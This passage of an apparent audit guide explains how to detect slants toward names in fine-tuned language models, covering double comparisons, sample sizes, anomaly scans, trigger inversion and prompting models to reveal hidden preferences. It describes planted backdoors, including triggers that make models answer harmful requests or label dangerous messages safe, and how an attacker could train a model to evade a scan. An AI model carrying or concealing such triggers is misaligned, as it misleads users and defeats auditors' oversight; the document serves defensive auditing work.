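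The study has three weaknesses. Guey and colleagues rebuilt all the tests themselves and designed two of them, including the hiring test. Claude refused to choose a candidate, so the ranking includes only nine models, which is enough to rule out strong agreement between the tests but not weak agreement. None of the tests concerned a named company or politician, though there is no obvious reason why tests would agree more about banks than about gender.

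Berrayana and colleagues had found similar disagreement in 2025, with three methods and five mostly older models. Some of it may come from differences in the inputs. All three methods covered the same nationalities, but the multiple-choice test had about 3,000 questions on nationality, while the other two had 300 to 350 prompts each. On gender, the judge model ranked one model first and the sentiment classifier ranked it last. When asked why men are obsessed with sports, that model bluntly answered "They are competitive", which the judge scored 7 out of 10 for fairness. The judge gave a more careful answer from a Llama model 5 out of 10, perhaps because that answer repeated the word "obsession".

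Berrayana and colleagues nevertheless recommend relying on a model's rank among similar models instead of its absolute score. The later study by Guey and colleagues makes this advice hard to follow, because even a single test may not rank similar models reliably. They estimate that the test based on written descriptions would need about 248 items, up from 40, to do so, and that one of their other tests would need about 1,000.

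Conclusions from one test should be limited to what that test measured. If a summariser describes one bank more favourably than others, the auditor can report that about its summaries, but can't conclude that it would also recommend that bank to a customer, or that it is more biased than a competitor's summariser. An audit of a product with several uses needs a separate test for each.

### The double comparison

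An auditor can avoid much of this difficulty by measuring the fine-tuned model and its base model with the same instrument. The auditor finds the gap between the name under test and the comparison names in each model, then subtracts the base model's gap from the fine-tuned model's. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

Here are the shares of positive summaries in the bank example:

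| | Bank under test | Comparison banks | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 65% | 43% | 22 points |
| Base model | 42% | 41% | 1 point |

change due to fine-tuning = (65 − 43) − (42 − 41) = 21 points

The subtraction removes the 1-point slant toward the bank that the base model already had. It also removes the general change in tone from fine-tuning, which made summaries of the comparison banks 2 points more positive. Any consistent classifier error, such as scoring all banking news slightly low, largely cancels as well.

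The correction is small here but can change the conclusion. If a base model wrote positive summaries 60% of the time for Google and 45% of the time for comparison companies, its gap would be 15 points. If the fine-tuned model's rates were 62% and 47%, its gap would also be 15 points, so the fine-tuning would have contributed nothing to it.

A before-and-after check without comparison names can also understate a planted slant. The summaries from one of Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov's models had mainly become harsher about everyone except the favoured name, so checking that name alone would have shown a change of only 2 points. If the original model treated all the names alike, comparing that change with the change for the other names would have shown a difference of about 21 points.

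#### Comparing the change with ordinary changes

Fine-tuning shifts a model's preferences somewhat even when the data are neutral, so the auditor also needs to know how much the preference for a name normally changes. To find out, the auditor calculates the change separately for each comparison bank. If there are 19 of them and their changes range from −6 to +8 points around the average, a change of +21 for the bank under test is clearly unusual. It would not be unusual if several of the others had moved by 15 or 20 points.

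This also gives a simple significance test. If the bank under test were no different from the rest, it would have a 1 in 20 chance of showing the largest increase among the 20 banks. The test cannot give stronger evidence than that without more comparison names, however many articles the auditor uses.

#### Keeping the conditions equal

The fine-tuned model and the base model need the same inputs, sampling settings and system prompt (the instructions a developer puts before the user's text). A system prompt can create a preference by itself. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* told models that they were "Kingo", a fictional assistant, and the models then strongly preferred the fictional company that had supposedly trained them. If the fine-tuned model runs with its usual system prompt and the base model runs without one, the auditor may blame the training for a preference that the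 prompt caused.

A raw pretrained model can be a poor basis for comparison because it may continue an article instead of summarising it. Adding a few example summaries to the prompt usually helps, but the fine-tuned model should then receive the same examples.

Changes in percentages near 0 or 100 also need careful interpretation. In Yan and colleagues' experiments, training Alpaca to praise OpenAI raised the share of favourable answers from 82% to 97%, and training it to favour one side on abortion raised the share from 35.5% to 73%. The abortion change is more than twice as large in percentage points, but the odds of a favourable answer rose about sevenfold for OpenAI and about fivefold for abortion. The auditor should choose between percentage points and odds before seeing the results.

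#### What the subtraction hides

The double comparison measures what the fine-tuning added, so it can't detect a slant that was already in the base model. In *Guided Intelligence*, Colville, Yang and colleagues tested models from ten companies, some built on Chinese base models, and found none completely free of Chinese state messaging. They report that developers who build on those base models struggle to remove this messaging. A customer of such a developer might receive a strongly slanted product that scores zero on the double comparison.

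Further training can also reduce a slant. Albergotti (2026), in *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows*, reports that one of DeepSeek's models claimed there was no evidence that detention camps for Uyghurs existed, while a model derived from it said the evidence showed they did. The auditor should therefore report both the 22-point gap, which measures how the product treats the bank now, and the 21-point change, which measures how much of that treatment the fine-tuning introduced.

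### When no base model is available

A customer who buys a finished service usually can't run the base model and may not know which one the supplier used. Colville and colleagues point out that the licences of many Chinese open models do not require developers to disclose that they used one.

If the supplier names a public base model, the auditor can download it. An earlier version of the same product is the next best choice, although a gap that appears in both versions could still come from fine-tuning they share. The auditor can also send the inputs to the supplier and ask for the base model's outputs, but this reveals the test and relies on the supplier's honesty.

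Otherwise, the auditor can run the same inputs through several models from other developers. If eight of them favour the bank by −3 to +4 points and the product favours it by 22, the usual associations in web text are unlikely to explain the whole gap. These reference models should do the same task in the same language, and preferably come from the same region, given the differences Buyl and colleagues found. But they differ from the product in many ways besides this fine-tuning. Llama 4 stood out in Anthropic's comparison at 66%, but that result doesn't imply that somebody planted a political slant in it.

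An auditor who has neither a base model nor reference models can only compare how the product treats this bank with how it treats the comparison names. That can show that the product treats this bank unusually well, but not where the preference came from.

### Why the result does not show intent

Even a clean double comparison shows only that the preference appeared or grew during fine-tuning, not whether anyone planted it. A supplier might have written flattering examples on purpose, or bought ordinary business news from a year when the bank happened to do well. The judge model that graded the training examples might also have given higher scores to those that favored the bank.

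The size of a shift doesn't show whether someone planted it. Parikh traced shifts of 11 to 24 points to preference optimisation, with no sign that anyone intended them. He measured brand choices rather than the tone of summaries, but a 21-point shift is within that range.

Some patterns are harder to explain as accidents, such as a model favoring one bank only when the reader is a pension fund. These patterns justify a closer look at the training data and its suppliers, but they do not show whether anyone intended the preference, or who did.

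### How many inputs a test needs

Chance also produces gaps between names, and a small test can't distinguish them from real ones. Osmonbekov reports that in the Oversight Board's test, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote four of five flyers about Chile's president and three of five about Japan's prime minister. A difference of one flyer is no evidence that the model treats the two leaders differently.

Before starting, the auditor chooses the smallest gap worth detecting and two error rates. The significance level, usually 5%, is the chance of a false alarm when there is no real difference. The power, usually 80%, is the chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists. For two percentages, the number of inputs needed under each name is

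*n* = [ *z*₁ √(2*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)) + *z*₂ √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) ]² / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two shares of positive outputs and *p̄* is their average. *z*₁ is 1.96 for a two-sided test at the 5% significance level, and *z*₂ is 0.84 for 80% power.

For shares of 41% and 65%, *p̄* is 0.53 and the formula gives

*n* = (1.96 × 0.706 + 0.84 × 0.685)² / 0.24² = 3.84 / 0.0576 ≈ 67

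Smaller gaps need far more inputs because the formula divides by the square of the gap:

| Test | Inputs per group |
|---|---|
| 41% against 65%, one name | about 67 |
| 41% against 46%, one name | about 1,540 |
| 41% against 65%, 1,000 names with a Bonferroni correction | about 206 |

The formula assumes a different set of articles for each name. Using the same articles for both names usually reduces the number of articles needed, because some of the variation between articles cancels out.

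The double comparison needs more outputs because each of its four percentages has its own sampling error. In the bank example, the auditor needs about 170 outputs in each of the four groups for 80% power. With 67 per group, the chance of detecting the 21-point change would be about 42%, so a non-significant result would be weak evidence that the model is unslanted.

In a sample of tens of thousands of articles, most pairs of names will show a statistically significant gap, because most models do have small preferences. Significance shows only that a gap is probably not zero. Judging whether it is larger than the background still requires comparing it with the gaps among the comparison names and in the base model.

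### False alarms across many names

An auditor with a list of possible targets of bias runs many tests. If a model had no preferences and the auditor tested 1,000 names at the 5% level, the model would appear slanted on about 50 of them by chance. With 20 names, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64% if the tests are independent.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests, so with 1,000 names, the threshold for each test is 0.05 / 1,000 = 0.00005. The chance of one or more false alarms across the list is then at most 5%. In the sample size formula, *z*₁ rises from 1.96 to 4.06, and the number of inputs per name rises from 67 to 206. An auditor who applied the stricter threshold but kept 67 inputs per name would have less than a 10% chance of detecting the gap between 41% and 65%.

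Running 206 inputs for every name on the list would produce 206,000 outputs. Scoring them at the 0.2 to 0.3 cents per rating that Popov paid would cost about $400 to $600, plus the cost of generating them.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the average share of false alarms among the flagged names, for example to 10%. The auditor sorts the names from smallest to largest *p*-value, which is the probability of a gap at least that large if the model treated the name like the others. The threshold is 0.0001 for the first name, 0.0002 for the second, and so on up to 0.1 for the thousandth. The auditor flags the last name that falls below its threshold and every name before it. If the tenth name is the last to pass, it needs only a *p*-value below 0.001, which is 20 times the Bonferroni threshold. This procedure works well for choosing names to investigate further, but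 an auditor who means to accuse a supplier should use the Bonferroni threshold.

Neither correction works unless the auditor counts every attempt. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, searched for everyday decisions in which a model playing people of different races, genders or political views made different choices. For each of 804 combinations of an activity and a type of group, they had a model write a scenario. If the scenario revealed no significant difference, they could have the model write another, up to three more times. They found 506 cases. They state that the *p*-values do not account for the repeated attempts and that the collection does not estimate how common such bias is.

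With four attempts at a 5% false-alarm rate, chance alone could produce a case for up to 19% of the combinations, or about 150 of the 804. Most of the 506 are therefore probably real, but the published *p*-values are not enough to identify which ones.

Auditors can easily mislead themselves by trying several rubrics or sets of articles and reporting the one with the clearest gap. Writing down the names, inputs, scoring method and threshold before running the test helps prevent this. Any name that came up during an exploratory search needs a second test on new articles.

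### Repeated outputs from the same input

If an auditor reaches 1,000 outputs by summarising 20 articles 50 times each, the outputs are not independent, even though the same article can produce different summaries. If one article describes a bank robbery, nearly all 50 summaries of it will be gloomy, and the fiftieth will add little information to the first few.

If *m* is the number of outputs per article and *ρ* is the correlation between outputs from the same article, the sample is worth only

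effective sample size = total outputs / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

With 50 outputs per article and a correlation of 0.3, the 1,000 outputs are equivalent to 1,000 / 15.7, or about 64, independent ones, fewer than the 67 needed for the easiest test in the table. More runs would hardly help, since even an unlimited number of summaries of those 20 articles would be equivalent to at most 20 / 0.3, or about 67. Summarising 1,000 different articles once each would take about as much computing and give 1,000 independent outputs.

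Using the same articles for every name reduces the problem, because an article about a robbery makes the summaries gloomy whichever bank it names. Some of the problem remains, because the effect of the name also varies between articles. For example, a model might favour a bank strongly in articles about lending but not at all in articles about robberies.

The safest analysis treats each article as one observation. The auditor averages the article's scores under each name, subtracts one average from the other, and tests whether these differences are above zero across the articles. For the double comparison, the auditor also subtracts the base model's difference for the same article before testing. Paraphrases of one template also count as a single observation, since they share most of their content.

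A few repeated runs are still useful when new articles are expensive, because they make each article's average more precise. They can also show whether the model's answers are stable. Guey and colleagues ran each item three times to check this, with the model set to always pick the most probable word. They estimated the reliability of their tests from the differences between items.

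## Scanning a list of candidate names

An auditor who suspects a slant but has no particular name in mind can run a list of names through the model and look for one that changes the outputs more than the others. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov proposed such a scan to detect the slanted models they had built. It needs only black-box access, a collection of test articles and a list of candidate names.

### How the scan works

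For a summariser, the steps are:

1. Run the model on every test article as it stands and keep the summaries.
2. Put one candidate name into every article and run the model again.
3. Convert each summary into a vector, a list of several hundred numbers, using an encoder that gives similar vectors to texts with similar meanings.
4. For each article, measure the distance between the vectors of the two summaries.
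5. Average the distances over all the articles, which gives one number for the name.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for every other name, then flag any name whose average is far above the median.

The number for each name is therefore

distance(name) = average over all articles of ‖ vector with the name − vector without it ‖

The double bars stand for Euclidean distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences between corresponding numbers in two vectors. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov mention Euclidean distance in one sentence and cosine similarity in another. Cosine similarity depends on the angle between the vectors. The choice makes little difference if the encoder gives every vector a length of 1, because the squared distance then equals 2 × (1 − cosine similarity).

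The auditor should set the model to always pick the most probable word, so that random variation between runs doesn't add to the distances. If the service doesn't allow that, the auditor can estimate this variation by summarising the original articles twice and measuring the distance between the two sets of summaries.

The name itself can also change the vector, as it did in the experiment on book plots, so the auditor should mask the main name in both summaries before encoding them.

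### Why the direction of the slant does not matter

Because distance has no sign, the auditor doesn't have to decide in advance whether to look for praise or hostility. The vector moves if "The firm cut 300 jobs" in a summary changes to either "The firm streamlined its workforce" or "The firm callously threw 300 people out of work".

The scan can also detect a slant that has little to do with tone. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov trained one summariser to suggest success in its summaries, and it turned the article about the escaped lion into "a success story for a lion". An auditor would be unlikely to write a rubric item for that slant, but the scan assumes only that the slant changes the outputs in some way.

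However, a large distance doesn't show what changed. An encoder built to group texts by meaning will probably respond more to a change of subject than to a change of adjective. A model that adds a sentence about cars whenever it reads "Toyota" could therefore score higher than one that makes every summary about Toyota a little warmer.

### The anomaly index

To decide which distances are unusually large, Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov use the median absolute deviation, or MAD. This is the median of how far each value lies from the median of all the values. The anomaly index of a name is

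anomaly index = (distance − median distance) / (1.4826 × MAD)

and the scan flags the name if its index is above 2.24.

Here is the calculation for seven names:

| Name | Distance | Difference from the median, ignoring the sign | Anomaly index |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.20 | 0.03 | −1.0 |
| B | 0.21 | 0.02 | −0.7 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.01 | −0.3 |
| D | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.0 |
| E | 0.24 | 0.01 | 0.3 |
| F | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0.7 |
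| G | 0.60 | 0.37 | 12.5 |

The median distance is 0.23. The differences in the third column, sorted from smallest to largest, are 0, 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.37, so their median, the MAD, is 0.02. The index for G is 0.37 / (1.4826 × 0.02), or about 12.5, far above the threshold.

The constant 1.4826 puts the MAD on the same scale as a standard deviation. In a normal distribution, half the values lie within 0.6745 standard deviations of the centre, so the MAD is 0.6745 standard deviations, and 1 / 0.6745 is 1.4826. The threshold of 2.24 also comes from the normal distribution, where 97.5% of values lie within 2.24 standard deviations of the centre.

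The MAD works better here than a standard deviation because a single extreme name hardly affects it. G raises the mean of the seven distances to 0.28 and their standard deviation to 0.14, so G is only 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. With seven names, no distance can be more than 2.27 standard deviations above the mean. If F also had a distance of 0.60, F and G would each be only 1.5 standard deviations above the mean and neither would reach the threshold, but both would have an anomaly index of 12.5.

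Comparing each name with the list's median fails to reveal a slant that covers most of the list. If somebody trained a model to favour American companies and the auditor scanned 40 American companies, the median would reflect the slant and no company would stand out. The list should therefore include names from several countries and industries.

### The original test

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested the scan on three models with a slant planted on "Twitter", using 40 Fortune 500 company names as candidates. The scan identified "Twitter", but "Facebook" also had a high anomaly index, which they attribute to its similarity in meaning to "Twitter".

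This shows that the scan can work, but not how reliably. All three models had the same trigger, Twitter, which was one of the strongest that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tried. The scan might miss weaker triggers such as the United Nations or David Attenborough, which raised the share of positive summaries only about a third as much.

Slants also weaken as they pass from one developer to another. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov tested this in three ways, comparing the share of positive summaries with the original model's. When they added summaries from a slanted model to a new model's training data, the share rose by 12.5 points on articles with the trigger. When they slanted a pretrained model and then fine-tuned it to summarise, the share rose by 6.4 points. When they trained a slanted summariser further on ordinary articles, the share was only 3.6 points higher than the original model's. Someone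 who fine-tunes a downloaded model is in one of the last two situations, and the scan's success with Twitter is poor evidence that it would work in either.

#### False alarms in unslanted models

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov do not describe running the scan on a model without a planted slant, so they give no false-alarm rate. It is possible to estimate one. If the distances of unslanted names follow a normal distribution, each name has a 1.25% chance of an index above 2.24, since half of the remaining 2.5% lies at the low end. With 40 independent names, the chance of at least one false alarm is

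1 − 0.9875⁴⁰ = 40%

The true rate is probably higher. A MAD calculated from 40 names has a standard error of about 18%, and when the estimate is too low, ordinary names look extreme. The distances also may not be normally distributed, because a few odd or very famous names can change the outputs far more than the rest do.

A single name just above 2.24 is therefore weak evidence of a slant. Raising the threshold to 3.0 would reduce the chance of a false alarm among 40 names to about 5%, again assuming a normal distribution. It is better to run the same scan on the base model, or on several models the auditor has good reason to trust, and count how many names the scan flags.

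### A larger scan on newer models

In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested a similar method on open models with 1 to 70 billion weights. They built about 800 models with planted triggers. Each trigger made its model write negatively, answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse, or label dangerous messages as safe. For each scan, they made a list of candidates from the planted trigger and about 24,000 random tokens (words or pieces of words) in the model's vocabulary. They inserted each candidate into about 150 prompts and ranked the candidates by how often the planted behaviour appeared.

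The planted trigger ranked first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. By chance, it would rank first about once in 24,000 scans, so comparing candidates does far better than chance on newer models. Some of the failures occurred because the models had barely learned the planted behaviour. Sentiment steering, for example, never worked on more than 8% of prompts in the 7- and 70-billion-weight models.

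Hughes and colleagues also trained matching models without the planted examples, a comparison the 2021 test lacks. In three models trained to label dangerous messages as safe, the trigger worked on 83% to 100% of prompts, and no candidate stood out as much in the clean versions.

The scan had advantages that an auditor of a commercial product would lack. The trigger was always on the list, and Hughes and colleagues inserted each candidate in the position used in training. They also knew which behaviour to count, while the distance scan is meant for an auditor who doesn't. Many of their triggers were ordinary strings such as "pls", which has far fewer associations than the name of a company or a politician.

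Even so, false hits were common. In one model trained to mislabel dangerous messages, 97% of the random tokens had the same effect as the trigger, so ranking first did not distinguish the trigger from them. In another, the trigger ranked 23rd because other tokens changed the label more often. A distance scan would have a similar problem with a summariser that rewrites its summary whenever any name changes, because the MAD would be large and even a strong slant might not stand out.

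#### A slant against one person

One set of models wrote negatively about Elon Musk. In the most affected version of each model, 55% to 100% of the answers that discussed him were negative, compared with 3% or fewer of the answers to prompts that didn't mention him. Hughes and colleagues describe this kind of slant as invisible to a token search and to anyone who doesn't already suspect who the target is.

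Scoring is part of the difficulty. The judge model rated negativity towards Musk in particular, so the person running the scan had to know the target already. Someone running a distance scan doesn't need to know the target, but Musk's name still has to be on the list.

#### When related names react too

Hughes and colleagues trained some models on phrases that referred to Joe Biden, such as "POTUS Joe", but never his full name. In one 8-billion-parameter model, "Donald Trump" and "Barack Obama" also triggered the planted behaviour, on up to 97% of prompts. The model had apparently learned to react to prominent American politicians in general.

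This resembles the result for Facebook, and it helps the auditor, because a scan may detect a slant even if the list contains only a name related to the real target. But an auditor can't rely on this. When Yan and colleagues trained a chatbot to be hostile to Biden, its answers about Trump hardly changed.

### Slants that the scan can miss

The most obvious gap is that the scan misses any name that isn't on the list. *UniGuardian* (2025) proposes a comparison that needs no list. It hides random words in a prompt and checks whether the response changes noticeably. An auditor could adapt this by hiding each name in the documents the product handles. But hiding a word that is essential to the task also changes an unslanted model's response, as *UniGuardian* points out, and the main company's name in a business article is usually essential.

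A weak slant may not raise a name's average distance enough for the scan to flag it. In the example with seven names, the scan flags a name only if its distance is at least 0.066 above the median. Suppose a name would otherwise be at the median, and the slant adds 0.2 to the distance of each summary it affects. The slant would then have to affect a third of all summaries to reach the threshold. If it affected 10%, the average would rise by only 0.02 and the anomaly index would be 0.7.

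Averaging can also hide a strong slant that appears only in certain articles. If a model heavily praises a bank only in articles about pensions, and these make up 5% of the test set, the other 95% will dilute the effect. The auditor can calculate the distances separately for each subject, or compare the largest 5% of distances for each name as well as the averages, but each extra comparison adds to the risk of false alarms.

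The auditor could also refine the scan by averaging the difference vectors before measuring length. Unrelated changes point in different directions and mostly cancel out, while a consistent slant shifts many summaries the same way. Over 1,000 articles, independent random changes of length 0.23 average out to a vector of length about 0.007, but a consistent shift of 0.02 remains 0.02. A name's ordinary associations, such as cars for Toyota, are also consistent, so the auditor still has to compare names with one another.

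An attacker who knows about the scan could train a model to evade it by penalising differences between the outputs with and without the trigger. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov already included such a penalty in their training, and strengthening it made the outputs more alike but also weakened the slant. An attacker who wants a strong effect on most articles therefore can't easily hide it from the scan, though the scan may miss a weak or occasional effect even without this evasion.

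### Names that change the outputs for good reasons

The scan can also flag a name that the model treats fairly. If the auditor inserts "Boeing" into an article about a bakery recalling its bread, the summary may describe the company as a planemaker or leave out the bread altogether. An obscure company's name would cause fewer such changes. If a list mixes famous and obscure names, the scan will therefore tend to flag the famous ones.

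Some company names are also ordinary words. "Target" and "Gap" may confuse a model in sentences where "Microsoft" would not, particularly if the software that inserts the names produces awkward grammar. Reading a few altered articles for each name will usually reveal these problems.

A double comparison helps with both problems. The auditor also scans the base model, subtracts its distance for each name from the fine-tuned model's, and calculates the anomaly index from the differences.

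### The cost of a scan

Scanning a list of names requires one output for every pairing of a name with an article, plus one for each original article. The summarisation test set that Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov used contains 11,332 BBC articles. Scanning 40 names on all of them would add about 453,000 summaries (40 × 11,332) to the run on the originals, and scanning 1,000 names would add more than 11 million. *BackFlush* (2026), which proposes a way to detect and remove planted triggers, notes that the computation needed for an exhaustive search grows at least in proportion to the size of the search.

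Scoring can be expensive too, since a single scan of 24,000 candidates on 150 prompts produces 3.6 million outputs. Hughes and colleagues used Claude for their main results but considered it too expensive for the slant against Musk, so they scored those outputs with a small open model. An encoder is cheaper still, because it only has to convert each text into a vector.

Most of the computation is avoidable because the scan doesn't need the full test set. Suppose the distance for a given name varies between articles with a standard deviation of 0.15. With 200 articles, the standard error of the average is 0.011, well below the spread of about 0.03 between ordinary names in the example. Using all 11,332 articles would reduce it to 0.0014 but would hardly change which names stand out.

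An auditor with 1,000 names could therefore scan in two stages:

| Stage | Names | Articles | Summaries, including the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick scan | All 1,000 | 200 | 200,200 |
| Closer scan | About 23 with an index above 2, and 100 chosen at random from the full list | 1,000 new ones | About 124,000 |

The total is about 324,000 summaries, fewer than a full scan of 40 names would need. If the model has no slant and the distances are normally distributed, about 23 of the 1,000 names will pass the quick scan by chance. The closer scan includes the 100 random names to provide a new median and MAD. The names that passed can't provide these because they are all unusual.

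The threshold in the closer scan still has to allow for all 1,000 names. New articles remove sampling luck but not real differences between names, so the most unusual of 1,000 harmless names will be unusual again. Under a normal distribution, a threshold of 3.9 keeps the chance of any false alarm to about 5%.

### Following up a flagged name

The auditor should first read the pairs of summaries with the largest distances. Twenty are often enough to see whether the model has added background facts, misread the name or changed how it portrays the company. If the only difference is that "the company" has become "the planemaker", the flag is probably harmless.

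If the portrayal has changed, the auditor runs a substitution test on new articles to find the direction of the change, and repeats the test on the base model if possible. The comparison names should be more similar to the flagged name than those in the scan, which may have compared a regional bank with oil companies and supermarkets.

The auditor should also test names related to the flagged one. If a scan flags Twitter and Facebook, the auditor should try other social networks, the companies' former names and the people who run the companies. The name with the strongest effect is the most likely target, but the difference may be small. An auditor who tried Trump and Obama on the model trained to react to Biden would have found only a small difference between them. In such a case, the auditor can report which group of names the model treats differently, but not which name was the intended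 target.

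## Searching when the favoured name is unknown

An auditor with no plausible list of names to scan can use a program to search the model's vocabulary for words that change its output, or try to prompt the model to output the name in conversation. Researchers have had some success with both approaches on models they altered themselves, but those models had little in common with a summariser that describes one bank slightly too favourably.

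### Trigger inversion

Trigger inversion starts from a suspected output and searches for the input words that most raise its probability. For example, if an auditor suspects that some phrase makes a review classifier label bad reviews "positive", a program can add different words to a set of bad reviews and keep the words that make "positive" most likely.

Researchers first developed the method for image classifiers, where a program can change each pixel slightly and keep moving in whichever direction helps. Words can't be changed in such small steps, and there are too many phrases to try them all. A vocabulary of 150,000 tokens gives more than 3 quadrillion three-token phrases. Li, Yang and colleagues therefore built up the phrase one token at a time in *Inverting Trojans in LLMs* (2025). They improved the method in *CSO-LLM* (2026) and tested it on more and larger models.

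The main example is Flan-T5-small, a Google model fine-tuned to label film reviews as positive or negative. The researchers added the phrase "Tell me seriously" to 0.5% of the negative training reviews and labelled those reviews positive. The finished model labelled every negative test review that contained the phrase as positive. It still labelled 90.9% of ordinary reviews correctly, compared with 92% for a model trained without the altered reviews.

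#### Why the obvious score fails

The obvious way to score a candidate phrase *z* is to measure how far it moves the model from the right label to the suspected one:

*M*(*z*) = average over negative reviews of [ *p*("negative") − *p*("positive") ], with *z* added to each review

The score is close to +1 if the model still assigns nearly all probability to the right label, and close to −1 if it assigns nearly all probability to "positive" for every negative review. A lower score therefore means a stronger candidate.

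By this score, the ten best single tokens for the altered model included "Effective", "adept" and "infectious". The token "seriously" ranked 830th out of about 30,000, and the full phrase ranked 1,892nd among three-token phrases. Words of praise outrank the real trigger because they make a review more positive. Li and colleagues point out that a model isn't making a mistake when it responds to "magnificent" by leaning towards "positive". The score also failed to distinguish the altered model from an unaltered one. The best three-token phrase scored −0.999 in the altered model and −0.997 in the unaltered one.

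#### Penalising ordinary praise

The 2025 version dealt with this partly by excluding words. It scored each token by how strongly the model, before any fine-tuning, associated it with "positive", and dropped the 3,088 tokens with a probability above 80%. The limit is hard to set because a strict one can remove the trigger itself. The altered model gave "seriously" on its own at least a 98% probability of being positive.

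The 2026 version uses the model's internal activations instead, so the auditor needs white-box access. For each negative review, the program records a vector from one layer of the model and then measures how the vector shifts when the candidate phrase is added. It compares this shift with the direction from that review to genuinely positive reviews. The penalty *C*(*z*) is the average cosine similarity between the two directions. Words of praise have a high penalty because they move a review towards the positive ones. The planted phrase has a low penalty, presumably because the model learned it as a shortcut to the label and not as a sign of a good film. The combined score is

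*J*(*z*) = *M*(*z*) + *λ* × *C*(*z*)

where *λ* sets the weight of the penalty. With *λ* = 50, "Effective" scores 0.241 + 50 × 0.327 = 16.6, and "seriously" scores 0.798 + 50 × 0.100 = 5.8. "Effective" falls from 1st place to 2,354th, while "seriously" rises from 830th to 2nd.

The search then takes these steps:

1. Pick a label to suspect and calculate *J* for every single token.
2. Keep the 20 tokens with the lowest scores.
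3. Extend each of the 20 with every token in the vocabulary, in every order, and keep the 20 best phrases.
4. Repeat step 3 until the best score improves by less than 5%.
5. Do the same for every other label.
6. Flag the model if the best phrases for one label make it unusually confident in that label.

Li and colleagues choose the layer and *λ* by planting their own trigger, the letters "nb cf", in copies of the model under test and using the settings that detect it best.

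#### How well it works

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, the largest model in the 2026 tests, to sort questions into seven topics. They planted the phrase "Tell me seriously" in 20 versions, half with wrong labels on the altered examples and half with correct ones, and compared these with 10 unaltered versions. A detection counted only if the search also identified the right label.

| Result for Qwen3-4B | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
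|---|---|---|
| Altered models detected | 19 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Unaltered models wrongly flagged | 1 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Tokens of the planted phrase recovered | 55 of 60 | 13 of 60 |

These are good results, but the search is slow. It took 1,400 minutes, or nearly a day, on one A100 processor for a model with only 0.6 billion weights. A faster version took 20 minutes, but it only detects that a trigger exists and doesn't recover the words.

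The penalty also makes the search miss some altered models. When Li and colleagues used "fabulous magnificent" as the trigger, the search detected none of the ten altered models. Those models had become sensitive to praise in general, and other positive words often worked as triggers too, with a median success rate of 42%, compared with 13% in the "Tell me seriously" models.

### Why a slant is harder to search for

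Trigger inversion requires the auditor to specify the suspected output. If a classifier has seven labels, the auditor can try all seven. A text generator can praise a bank in countless ways, so the auditor has no single output to specify. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (2026) lists the unknown target among the main obstacles to using inversion on language models. Li and colleagues also leave open-ended writing to future work, including biases that nobody planted maliciously.

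One alternative is to look for the output first, as BAIT, a method described in the same paper, does. A model trained to produce a fixed text will often complete it when given the first word, even without the trigger. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary, in turn, to a set of ordinary prompts. After most tokens, the model continues differently for each prompt. If one token leads to the same continuation every time, that continuation is probably the planted text.

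BAIT is suited to finding a planted slogan but not a slant, because a slanted summariser writes something different about every article. Other tests of inversion on language models have the same limit. For example, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes models whose triggers and outputs were random sentences of 5 to 20 words.

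An auditor could replace the label with a sentiment score and search for words that make the model's writing more favourable, but this would take a lot of computation. Li and colleagues searched about 58,000 English tokens for Qwen3. Testing each candidate on 50 articles would require 2.9 million summaries in the first round. The second round, with 20 phrases to extend and two possible orders, would require 116 million. A classifier's answer takes one calculation, while a summary takes one for every token and then has to be scored.

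A language model could shorten the search by proposing likely candidates. In *BadLLM-TG*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) had Llama 3.3 70B guess the trigger from training examples, insert its guess into clean texts, and revise it based on the suspect classifier's responses. In one case it picked out the stray letters "cf" and confirmed within three rounds that they changed the label. Retraining the classifiers with the triggers found this way cut the planted attacks' average success rate from 93% to 14%. But the researchers had the altered training data, with 20% of the examples poisoned, and their program could infer the target label from it. Without that data, the language model would have to guess names from general knowledge, which is close to scanning a list that the model wrote.

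The penalty on ordinary associations would be a problem even if the search took little compute. In the film reviews, a word that makes the text more positive in the usual way is a false lead, but in a slant audit, a company name that does so may be what the auditor wants to find. The penalty would probably make the search better at finding planted slants than inherited ones, but without it the search would return a list of compliments. Restricting the candidates to names would remove the compliments but turn the search back into a scan.

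### Getting the model to reveal the name

The simplest approach is to ask the model whom it favours. This takes almost no effort, but an auditor can't assume the answer is true. A model may deny a preference it has, or invent one because the question implies that it has one.

One way auditors can get past a denial is to write the start of the answer and have the model continue it, for instance from "The bank I have been trained to favour is". The model then has to supply a name or change the subject in mid-sentence. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) used this method on models that avoid subjects that are politically sensitive in China. One opening was "Human rights groups have described the treatment of Falun Gong detainees". Because the opening contains an accusation, it can also lead a model to make claims it has no basis for.

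Another approach is to have the model write the user's next message instead of its own. The auditor writes an opening question, and the model writes both sides of the conversation from there. The rationale in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) is that training to keep a secret may affect what the model writes as the assistant more than what it writes as the user. The auditor can also start the user's message. The study of censored models did this with general challenges, such as "Are you sure?", and with openings on the particular subject. These techniques count as black-box because they involve only text, but many commercial services don't let customers start the model's answer or have it continue the user's message.

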